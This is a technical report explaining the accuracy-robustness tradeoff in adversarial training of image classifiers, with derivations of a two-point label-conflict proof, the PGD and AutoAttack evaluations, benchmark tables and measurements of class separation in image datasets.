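# The accuracy-robustness tradeoff in adversarial training and its theoretical explanations

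## What adversarial training does and what it costs in accuracy

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training searches for such copies during training and teaches the classifier to give them the original photograph's label. The method partly works, but classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Researchers call this the accuracy-robustness tradeoff. They have measured it many times but still disagree about its cause.

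### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a long list of numbers, and returns one score for each of K classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability the network assigns to a class is its confidence in that class. A network with 90% confidence is not necessarily right 90% of the time.

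Training compares these probabilities with a target, usually a one-hot label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others. The mismatch is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-hot label equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%, and it reaches zero only at 100%. At each training step, a program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

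The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible expected error or loss for a known distribution of inputs and labels, but it can still be wrong. If 70% of the images identical to a certain blurry one show cats and 30% show dogs, the classifier that minimizes errors predicts "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. The one that minimizes cross-entropy assigns a probability of 70% to cat and 30% to dog. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so theorists mostly use Bayes-optimal classifiers in small invented problems where the classifier can be calculated. There, it helps them tell whether accuracy is lost because learning is imperfect or because the training objective itself favors a less accurate classifier.

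### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally for an image x that the classifier labels correctly. An altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier puts it in a different class, its distance from x is at most ε (epsilon), and it is still a valid image. The set of all inputs within ε of x is called the perturbation ball, and the attacker may choose any valid image in it.

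The meaning of the limit depends on how distance is measured. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The most common setting in research is ε = 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest single change. Each number may therefore change by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, and all of them may change at once. Another common measure, the $\ell_2$ norm, is the straight-line length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

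Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument that classifiers should ignore small changes to an image. If a camera or file format discards differences smaller than one step in 255, a classifier has no good reason to react to them. This argument only covers changes of up to one step, but the usual limit is eight. At eight steps, the case for ignoring changes depends on an assumption about the data, namely that the picture still shows the same thing.

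"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a weighted sum to show why tiny changes do so much damage. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 color pixels, or 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by about 96 times the average weight size while moving each value by only about 3% of its range. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they are also fragile. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255.

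### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The inner part maximizes the loss on an image over all permitted changes. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep this worst loss small on average. If the worst loss is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network on that image.

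Nobody can check every point of the ball. Even counting only whole numbers, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options. Mądry and colleagues therefore search with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which here climbs the loss instead of descending it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The search begins at a random point in the ball. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss, and each value moves by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. The CIFAR-10 recipe uses seven steps of size 2 and lets each value change by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a color value is 120 in the original image and the random start moves it to 123. If its gradient stays positive, the value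 goes to 125, 127, and then 129, and the projection sets it back to 128.

After the search, the program performs an ordinary training update on the altered image. It calculates the loss at x + δ, using the original label y, and adjusts the weights to lower it. By Danskin's theorem, from optimization, this also lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but in the experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the search 100,000 times around a handful of test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so a single run probably misses little that this kind of search could find. The seven extra gradient calculations per update make training require several times more computation.

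The label is the weak point of the procedure, because no person has checked that it is correct for x + δ. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Copying is harmless as long as every point in the ball around x belongs to the same class as x.

Two versions of the method are in common use, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set them side by side. In the first, every image in every batch is adversarial, which is the min-max objective above. In the second, half of each batch is clean and half is adversarial, so that training lowers the sum of two losses:

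$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

In this report, "mixed training" means this second version, and "adversarial training" without a qualifier means the first. Mixed training is older. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight, using a single-step attack that needs little compute.

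*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) still uses the same objective, with the same limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the strongest attack allowed. Leaving an example unchanged counts as an allowed attack, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

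Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, because when an attack fails, a better one might still find a point in the ball that fools the network. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it drops as attacks improve. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later attacked the public version of that model and reduced its accuracy to 44.04%.

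They also found that PGD can fail when a network's confidence in the correct class is almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, so it can make a network look robust without changing any of its predictions.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One tries to maximize cross-entropy, and the other tries to maximize a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks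 fail on it. The variety matters because a network can resist one attack but not another. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Any theory of the tradeoff that relies on robustness figures from before 2020 therefore deserves some suspicion.

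AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says researchers widely regard it as the most reliable evaluation, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses it for large photographs. However, AutoAttack's inventors proposed it only as a minimum, and *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defenses. One such attack lowered the CIFAR-10 score of MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step to a network after training, from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%.

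### The size of the cost

Training the same network with and without adversarial examples is the clearest way to measure the loss in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues used a smaller network and a perturbation limit of 0.03 (just under 8/255), and got 91.7% with ordinary training, 83.4% with mixed and 80.6% with adversarial.

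Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much less on easier images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.5% in the same experiment. On SVHN, a set of house numbers, adversarial training lowered it by 2.3 points compared with ordinary training, while mixed training raised it by 0.2 points, or about 18 test images in 9,000. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that mixed training cut the clean error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. A good explanation has to account for these cases as well as the larger losses. The effect also depends on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could end up giving every image the same class under adversarial training, even though ordinary training made them accurate.

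Papers that propose new defenses often report the clean and robust accuracy of the new model but not what the same network would have scored without the defense. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026) set out in *VanillaBench* to make this comparison for all 186 models then on RobustBench. Bunzel subtracted several reference figures from each model's clean accuracy, including the accuracy of the best ordinary model on public leaderboards and the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. An exact architectural match existed for 90 models. Bunzel used a related architecture for another 94, and the remaining two had no match.

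| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below same or related architecture | Points below exact same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
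| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Comparing with the best ordinary model overstates the loss in accuracy, because some of those models are far larger or were trained on enormous extra collections of images. The last column gives the closest estimate of the training method's effect. It shows a typical loss of about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at their usual limits, and about 14 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models.

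Even these numbers are rough, partly because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, whose training recipes differ. The reference accuracy for one popular architecture, WideResNet-28-10, is 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own ordinary model of that type scores 94.78%. The averages also include some unusual models. One of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries is a small network built for provable robustness, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Four others have robust accuracies below 2%, so they kept their clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness.

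As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Bunzel lists a MeanSparse model first, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, though the robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and adapted attacks have lowered MeanSparse's scores on both CIFAR sets. The CIFAR-10 leader beats the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues by more than 6 points in clean accuracy and almost 30 in robust accuracy. A more robust model can therefore be more accurate than a less robust one, but with the same network and data, ordinary training usually still gives higher clean accuracy.

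The proposed explanations for this loss of accuracy differ in what could remove it. Some attribute it to too little training data, which more images would fix, or to networks that cannot represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust. Others blame the labels copied from original images to their perturbed versions. Stutz and colleagues prove, in a two-point example, that this training can require opposite labels for the same input. The least hopeful explanation is that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different, so even unlimited data would leave a gap.

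## Two training points within reach of each other

Stutz and colleagues analyze an example with only two possible inputs, the numbers 0 and ε, which occur with probabilities $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. Input 0 always belongs to class 2, and input ε always belongs to class 1. A classifier can therefore label both inputs correctly every time, so the Bayes-optimal classifier has zero error.

The two points, 0 and ε, are ε apart, and the attacker may move an input by up to ε. The perturbation ball around each point therefore contains the other. Adversarial training gives every point in a ball the label of the example at its center, so each input can receive both labels. This label conflict arises even though every label in the data is correct and certain.

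Proposition 1 of the paper concerns the classifier that minimizes the expected cross-entropy loss under these conditions. Its clean error is $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$ with either adversarial or mixed training. Another claim concerns the paper's own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains the classifier to be less confident on perturbed inputs.

### When every training example is adversarial

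With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the scores for class 1 and class 2, and define

$$a = g_1(0) - g_2(0), \qquad b = g_1(\epsilon) - g_2(\epsilon).$$

The classifier predicts class 2 when the difference is negative and class 1 when it is positive. If it classifies both points correctly, then a < 0 and b > 0.

In these terms, the loss for label 2 is $\log(1+e^{a})$ at input 0 and $\log(1+e^{b})$ at input ε. The loss for label 1 is $\log(1+e^{-a})$ at 0 and $\log(1+e^{-b})$ at ε. For each training example, the attacker picks whichever of the two points gives the larger loss. The expected loss is therefore

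$$L(a,b) = p_0 \max\{\log(1+e^{a}), \log(1+e^{b})\} + (1-p_0)\max\{\log(1+e^{-a}), \log(1+e^{-b})\}.$$

The first term depends only on the larger of a and b, and the second only on the smaller. If the two differ, lowering the larger one until they are equal reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so a = b at the minimum. The best classifier for this objective therefore treats the two inputs identically, even though only the difference between them separates the classes.

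That leaves a single variable:

$$L(a) = p_0\log(1+e^{a}) + (1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-a}).$$

Its derivative is $\big(p_0 e^{a} - (1-p_0)\big)/(1+e^{a})$, which is zero when $e^{a} = (1-p_0)/p_0$. The minimum is therefore at

$$a = b = \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

If $p_0$ is above one half, this number is negative, and the classifier predicts class 2 everywhere. It is right at 0 and wrong at ε, the rarer input, so its clean error is $1-p_0$. If $p_0$ is below one half, the classifier predicts class 1 everywhere and is wrong at 0, which is now the rarer input, so its clean error is $p_0$.

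The proof lets the attacker choose only 0 or ε, although the balls also contain every number in between. This doesn't affect the result, because extra choices could only raise the loss, and they don't raise it for a classifier whose scores are the same along the whole line.

If $p_0 = 0.7$, then a and b both equal log(3/7), or about −0.85, and the classifier gives class 2 a probability of $1/(1+3/7) = 0.7$ at both points. It misclassifies every example at ε, so its clean error is 30%. Collecting more data would not change this error, because 0.7 is the true frequency and not an estimate from a sample.

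Stutz and colleagues explain the result by saying that adversarial training "enforces high-confidence predictions in contradicting classes". This is accurate as a description of the targets. The one-hot label of the example at 0 sets a target of 100% confidence in class 2 throughout its ball, and the label of the example at ε sets a target of 100% confidence in class 1 throughout an overlapping ball. But no classifier can meet both targets, and the one that minimizes the loss has only 70% confidence, because it weights the two labels by how often each occurs. Higher confidence would increase the loss, as the following losses for $p_0 = 0.7$ show. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

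| Classifier | Adversarial loss | Clean loss | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at both points, with 90% confidence | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| Right at both points, with 60% confidence | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0% | 100% |
| Class 2 at both points, with 99% confidence | 1.39 | 1.39 | 30% | 30% |
| Class 2 at both points, with 70% confidence | 0.61 | 0.61 | 30% | 30% |

In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this compromise for larger collections of points from two classes. They draw a graph whose nodes are the training points, and they connect two points of different classes whenever their perturbation balls overlap. A point's worst-case confidence is the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct class anywhere in the point's ball. The worst-case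 confidences of two connected points can add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the two classes sum to 1 at an input in both balls. Bhagoji and colleagues also show the converse, that for any set of values that respects this limit, some classifier achieves it.

For the two-point example, this means choosing a worst-case confidence q for the point at 0, leaving at most 1 − q for the point at ε, and minimizing $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. The answer is again q = 0.7. In a larger graph, the best confidences depend on the balance of classes within a group of conflicting points. If one example of class 1 conflicts with three equally frequent examples of class 2 and with nothing else, the best worst-case confidences are 1/4 for the lone example and 3/4 for the others. This holds even if the classes are balanced in the data as a whole. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that when ε is large,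 the optimal classifier may give a training point's true class less probability than the opposite class.

### When half of each batch is clean

Mixed training adds the ordinary loss on clean examples. With two classes and equal weights, this is not enough to get the point at ε classified correctly, even though that point always has its correct label in the clean half of the batch.

Suppose first that a ≤ b, as in any classifier that is right at both points. The attacker then moves each example to the other point, where its label has the lower confidence. Grouping the loss by the place where each example ends up gives

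$$L(a,b) = \big[p_0\log(1+e^{a}) + (1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-a})\big] + \big[p_0\log(1+e^{b}) + (1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-b})\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss at input 0, where clean examples have label 2 and weight $p_0$, and adversarial copies of ε have label 1 and weight $1-p_0$. The second bracket is the corresponding loss at input ε, where adversarial copies of 0 have label 2 and clean examples have label 1. Each is the one-variable loss from before, so each reaches its minimum at $\log((1-p_0)/p_0)$.

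Now suppose a > b. The attacker leaves every example where it is, and the total is twice the clean loss, $2p_0\log(1+e^{a}) + 2(1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-b})$. Lowering a or raising b reduces the total, so the minimum again lies where a = b, at the same value. The clean error is then $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$, as with adversarial training.

With $p_0 = 0.7$, the clean half of the batch supplies the true label at ε, label 1, with a weight of 0.3, and the adversarial half supplies the false label, label 2, with a weight of 0.7. At both inputs, the network is trained on the same 70-to-30 mixture of labels as it would be if the classes really were uncertain.

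The proposition predicts no difference between the two methods, but Stutz and colleagues got higher clean accuracy from mixed training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This prediction no longer follows if the weights are changed or a third class is added.

### The tradeoff in its smallest form

The two-point example also shows a tradeoff between clean and robust error that doesn't depend on cross-entropy. With two inputs and two classes, there are only four possible classifiers. The one that is right at both points answers class 2 at 0 and class 1 at ε. The attacker can make both answers wrong by moving each input to the other's position, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers class 2 gives the same answer wherever the attacker moves the input, so with $p_0 = 0.7$, its clean and robust errors are both 30%. Always answering class 1 gives 70% for both, and swapping the correct answers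 gives 100% for both.

So any classifier with a clean error below 30% has a robust error of 100%. Giving up 30 points of clean accuracy gains 70 points of robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues correctly say that adversarial training cannot achieve both robustness and accuracy here, but no other training method could do better by these two measures. Adversarial training finds the classifier with the lowest possible robust error. The conflict comes from the definition of robust error, which counts an answer of "1" at ε as a mistake whenever the attacker started from 0.

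Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, had already used two nearby points with opposite labels to attack this definition, and they called the resulting tradeoff an "illusion". They argue that if moving an input changes its true class, a classifier is right to change its answer and should not be penalized. They propose counting a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, would put the input in the same class before and after. A classifier that agrees with the reference everywhere then has no adversarial errors. They also prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, minimizing a weighted sum of clean and adversarial error gives a Bayes-optimal classifier.

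They also show that the ordinary definition is harmless when the Bayes-optimal classifier never changes its answer within ε of any input that occurs. Both inputs in the two-point example violate this condition.

This is a convincing view of what robustness ought to mean, but it helps less with training, because the program that generates adversarial examples has no access to a reference classifier. The program gives each adversarial example the label of the original point, as the ordinary definition does. A network trained this way still loses accuracy, whichever definition one prefers.

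### Using fewer adversarial examples

Mixed training need not weight its two losses equally. The following calculation is this report's own and extends the proof above. Let α be the weight on the adversarial loss and 1 − α the weight on the clean loss, with α below 1/2. For a ≤ b, grouping the loss by place as before gives two separate problems, with solutions

$$e^{a} = \frac{\alpha(1-p_0)}{(1-\alpha)p_0}, \qquad e^{b} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-p_0)}{\alpha p_0}.$$

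When α is below 1/2, a really is smaller than b, so this is a valid solution. It is also the overall minimum, because the loss is convex. The classifier is right at 0 if a is negative and right at ε if b is positive. Both hold only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\},$$

which simplifies to $\alpha < \min(p_0, 1-p_0)$. The adversarial share of the loss has to be smaller than the share of the rarer class. For $p_0 = 0.7$, α must be below 0.3.

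| Weight on adversarial loss | Confidence in the correct class at 0 | Confidence in the correct class at ε | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 79% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

As the adversarial weight α grows, the classifier's confidences shift gradually, but its predictions change abruptly at α = 0.3. Just below that value, it makes no clean errors but resists no attacks, while just above it, the classifier predicts the same label for every input. Raising α beyond 0.5 has no further effect because the two training inputs already have identical scores.

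A single pair of points therefore gives a sudden switch rather than the adjustable balance that people usually want from mixed training. A data set with many separate pairs could still produce a gradual change. A pair in which one class makes up 45% of the examples would switch at α = 0.45, and one with a 5% minority would switch at α = 0.05. As α rises, the classifier would get the minority points wrong a few at a time, starting with the most heavily outnumbered.

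### Three classes in reach of one another

The second claim of the proposition depends on there being only two classes. To see this, take three equally frequent points, each from a different class and each within ε of the other two. This calculation is also the report's own. Under half-and-half training, let the classifier give each point a probability s for its own class and (1 − s)/2 for each of the others. If s is at least 1/3, the attacker moves each example to one of the other two points, and the loss per example is

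$$-\log s - \log\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

This is smallest at s = 1/2. Each point then gets 50% confidence in its own class and 25% in each of the others, so the classifier is right on all three clean inputs. The total loss is log 8, or about 2.08, compared with log 9, or about 2.20, for a classifier that assigns probability 1/3 to every class everywhere. No asymmetric classifier has a lower loss. The problem is the same after any relabeling of the three classes and their points, and the loss is convex, so averaging an asymmetric solution over all relabelings never increases the loss.

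The results differ because all the adversarial copies at a point carry the same wrong label in the two-class example, whereas with three classes, each class divides its adversarial copies between two other points. For every unit of correct labels from clean examples, a point then receives half a unit of each wrong label, so the correct label is the most common.

With K equally frequent classes, all within reach of one another, the point's own class still gets 50% and each of the others gets $1/(2(K-1))$, which is less than 6% for ten classes. The correct class ranks first as long as the adversarial weight α is below $(K-1)/K$. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, so the half-and-half batches in the proposition are exactly at the two-class limit.

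The classifier still has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move any example to a point where the classifier predicts another class. A third class also doesn't always preserve clean accuracy. Suppose the classes have frequencies of 70%, 15% and 15%. After half-and-half training, the classifier has about 63% confidence in the common class at each of the two rarer points, and 27% in the correct class. It misclassifies both points, so the clean error is 30%, as in the two-class example with $p_0 = 0.7$.

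If every example is adversarial, the best classifier assigns each class a probability equal to its overall frequency at every point, however many classes there are, so it always answers the most common class. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) has a matching result for robust accuracy rather than cross-entropy. For three points from three classes, if the attacker can move all three to the same input, the best robust classifier always answers the most common class. Its robust accuracy equals that class's share, which is one third if the shares are equal.

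Three balls can overlap in pairs without all three sharing an input. In that case, if no class outnumbers the other two combined, the best robust accuracy is one half. A classifier reaches it by choosing at random between two classes wherever their balls overlap.

### What has to hold for the proof to apply

The proof assumes that the classifier can set its scores at 0 and ε independently. Even a straight line with a free slope and intercept can do this. But an image network uses the same weights for every image, so changing its output for one image also changes its outputs for others.

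It also assumes that the attacker always finds the worst point and that training always reaches the lowest possible loss. In the example with $p_0 = 0.7$, the minimum loss under adversarial training is 0.61, and classifiers that are right at both clean points can get as low as 0.69. Training that stops slightly short of the minimum could therefore produce either a classifier that is right at both clean points or one that is not.

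At $p_0 = 0.5$ the gap disappears, and the adversarial loss is lowest at a = b = 0, a tie at both inputs. A classifier can come close to this minimum and still have the worst possible robust error. With a = −0.01 and b = 0.01, it makes no clean errors and its adversarial loss is 0.698, compared with the minimum of 0.693, but its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%.

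*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) addresses this problem more generally. Two-class cross-entropy is a convex loss, and no convex loss guarantees for every distribution that driving the adversarial loss to its minimum does the same for the robust error. For many convex losses, whether the guarantee holds for a particular distribution depends on whether the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It is when $p_0 = 0.7$, where the best classifier always answers class 2, but not when $p_0 = 0.5$, where always answering class 1 is just as good.

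The most demanding assumption is the distance between the points. Suppose they have frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 and are a distance d apart. If the attacker's limit ε is less than d/2, the balls of radius ε around them don't meet, and a classifier can be right throughout both. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, attribute the loss of accuracy to using one fixed radius for every input, and they instead let the radius vary with the distance to the other class. Their ideal classifier keeps the Bayes-optimal answer at every input that occurs and gives every other input the answer of its nearest neighbor among them. In the two-point example, it would switch classes halfway between the points, make no clean errors, and resist any change smaller than d/2.

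If ε is at least d, each point lies inside the other's ball, and the proposition applies. A short calculation made for this report shows that the clean error can be zero if ε is from d/2 up to d. In that range, the balls overlap, but neither contains the other point. No classifier can be right throughout both balls, so the robust error is at least 30%. But a classifier can give class 2 a probability of 70% in the overlap, the best compromise there, and still be fully confident in the correct class at both clean points. This reaches the minimum adversarial loss of 0.61. A classifier that gives 70% to class 2 everywhere has the same adversarial loss, but adding any weight on the clean loss favors the accurate one.

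A network might still lose clean accuracy in this range if it can't change its answer sharply enough between the overlap and the clean point, but its limited flexibility would then be part of the cause. The label conflict alone forces a clean error, as it does in the proposition, only if a training point of one class lies inside the perturbation ball of a training point of another class.

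## Do the perturbation balls of different classes meet in real data?

The two-point proof implies a clean error only if some training image lies within ε of a training image from another class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in four standard image datasets and found almost none. They concluded that the data do not force a classifier to trade accuracy for robustness. But other researchers have shown that a perturbation ball can contain images that people would assign to another class, even if it contains no other image from the dataset.

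### How far apart the classes are

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues ran an exact search for the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Balls of radius ε around images of different classes first touch when ε is half the smallest of these distances.

| Data set | ε in their experiments | Closest training pair | Closest test and training image | ε at which training balls first touch |
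|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

On CIFAR-10, even the closest two images from different classes differ by about 54 steps out of 255 in at least one color value, and the usual attacker may change each value by only 8, so the balls don't meet. On MNIST, they don't meet at an ε of 0.1 or at the larger 0.3 that many papers use, but the closest pair overlaps at 0.4, which some defenses aim for. The measurement on Restricted ImageNet covers only nine broad classes, not the thousand finer classes of the full collection.

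Yang and colleagues excluded a few images from these figures. The SVHN training set contains one image twice, labeled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and another image that is clearly mislabeled. Restricted ImageNet has three images that each appear once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy images. The duplicates' labels conflict even at ε = 0, so ordinary training faces them too. A handful of images among tens of thousands also cannot lower accuracy by several points.

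The accuracy of trained networks on their own training images also suggests that the balls of different classes rarely meet. In the two-point example with $p_0 = 0.7$, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 70%, even on the data it learned from. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached about 93% robust accuracy on its training images under ten steps of PGD, and 99.84% clean accuracy. On test images, these figures fell to 43.51% and 83.51%. The network could therefore fit nearly all of its training set robustly, and it lost accuracy mainly on new images.

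They also proved that a perfect classifier exists if every possible input of each class is at least 2r from every possible input of the other classes. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the rest. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. The classifier's scores also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness.

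The theorem applies to all inputs that could occur, whereas the measurements cover only the images in four datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that close images from different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. To show that an ordinary network architecture can represent a robust and accurate classifier, they trained networks on the test images as well. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 100% of the clean test images and 99.99% of the attacked ones. This rules out insufficient network capacity as one possible obstacle, but it doesn't show that a network can achieve these results on images it wasn't trained on.

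One of their control experiments weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. They assigned labels at random and repeated the search. On CIFAR-10, the closest training pair with different random labels was still 0.125 apart, twice the distance at which balls of radius 8/255 would touch. The average distance to the nearest differently labeled image was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. CIFAR-10 would therefore pass the separation test even if its labels were meaningless, because with 3,072 values per image and only 50,000 training images, almost any two images are far apart. Applied to these images, the theorem implies that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the random labels too, though nobody could learn to predict such labels on new images.

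*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that robust classifiers can exist even when no algorithm can reliably learn them. It constructs a family of distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on any of them, but every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy when averaged over the family. In each distribution, a single input value that an attacker can reverse reveals the label. The values that an attacker can't reverse also determine the label, but the rule for doing so changes from one distribution to the next.

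### The best possible robust accuracy on a fixed set of images

When ε is large enough, the balls of different classes overlap, and the overlaps limit how robust any classifier can be. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-class graph of Bhagoji and colleagues to a conflict hypergraph to work out this limit for any number of classes.

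Each training example v is a vertex with a weight $p_v$, its share of the data. A hyperedge is a set of examples, each from a different class, whose perturbation balls all share at least one input. It can contain from one vertex up to as many as there are classes, unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, which joins two.

Let $q_v$ be the worst-case confidence at v, as in the two-class graph. The limit on connected pairs now extends to every hyperedge, so the values $q_v$ of its members can add up to at most 1. For any values within these limits, there is again a classifier that achieves them. At each input, it gives each class a probability equal to the highest $q_v$ among the examples of that class whose balls contain the input. The examples with these highest values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary class.

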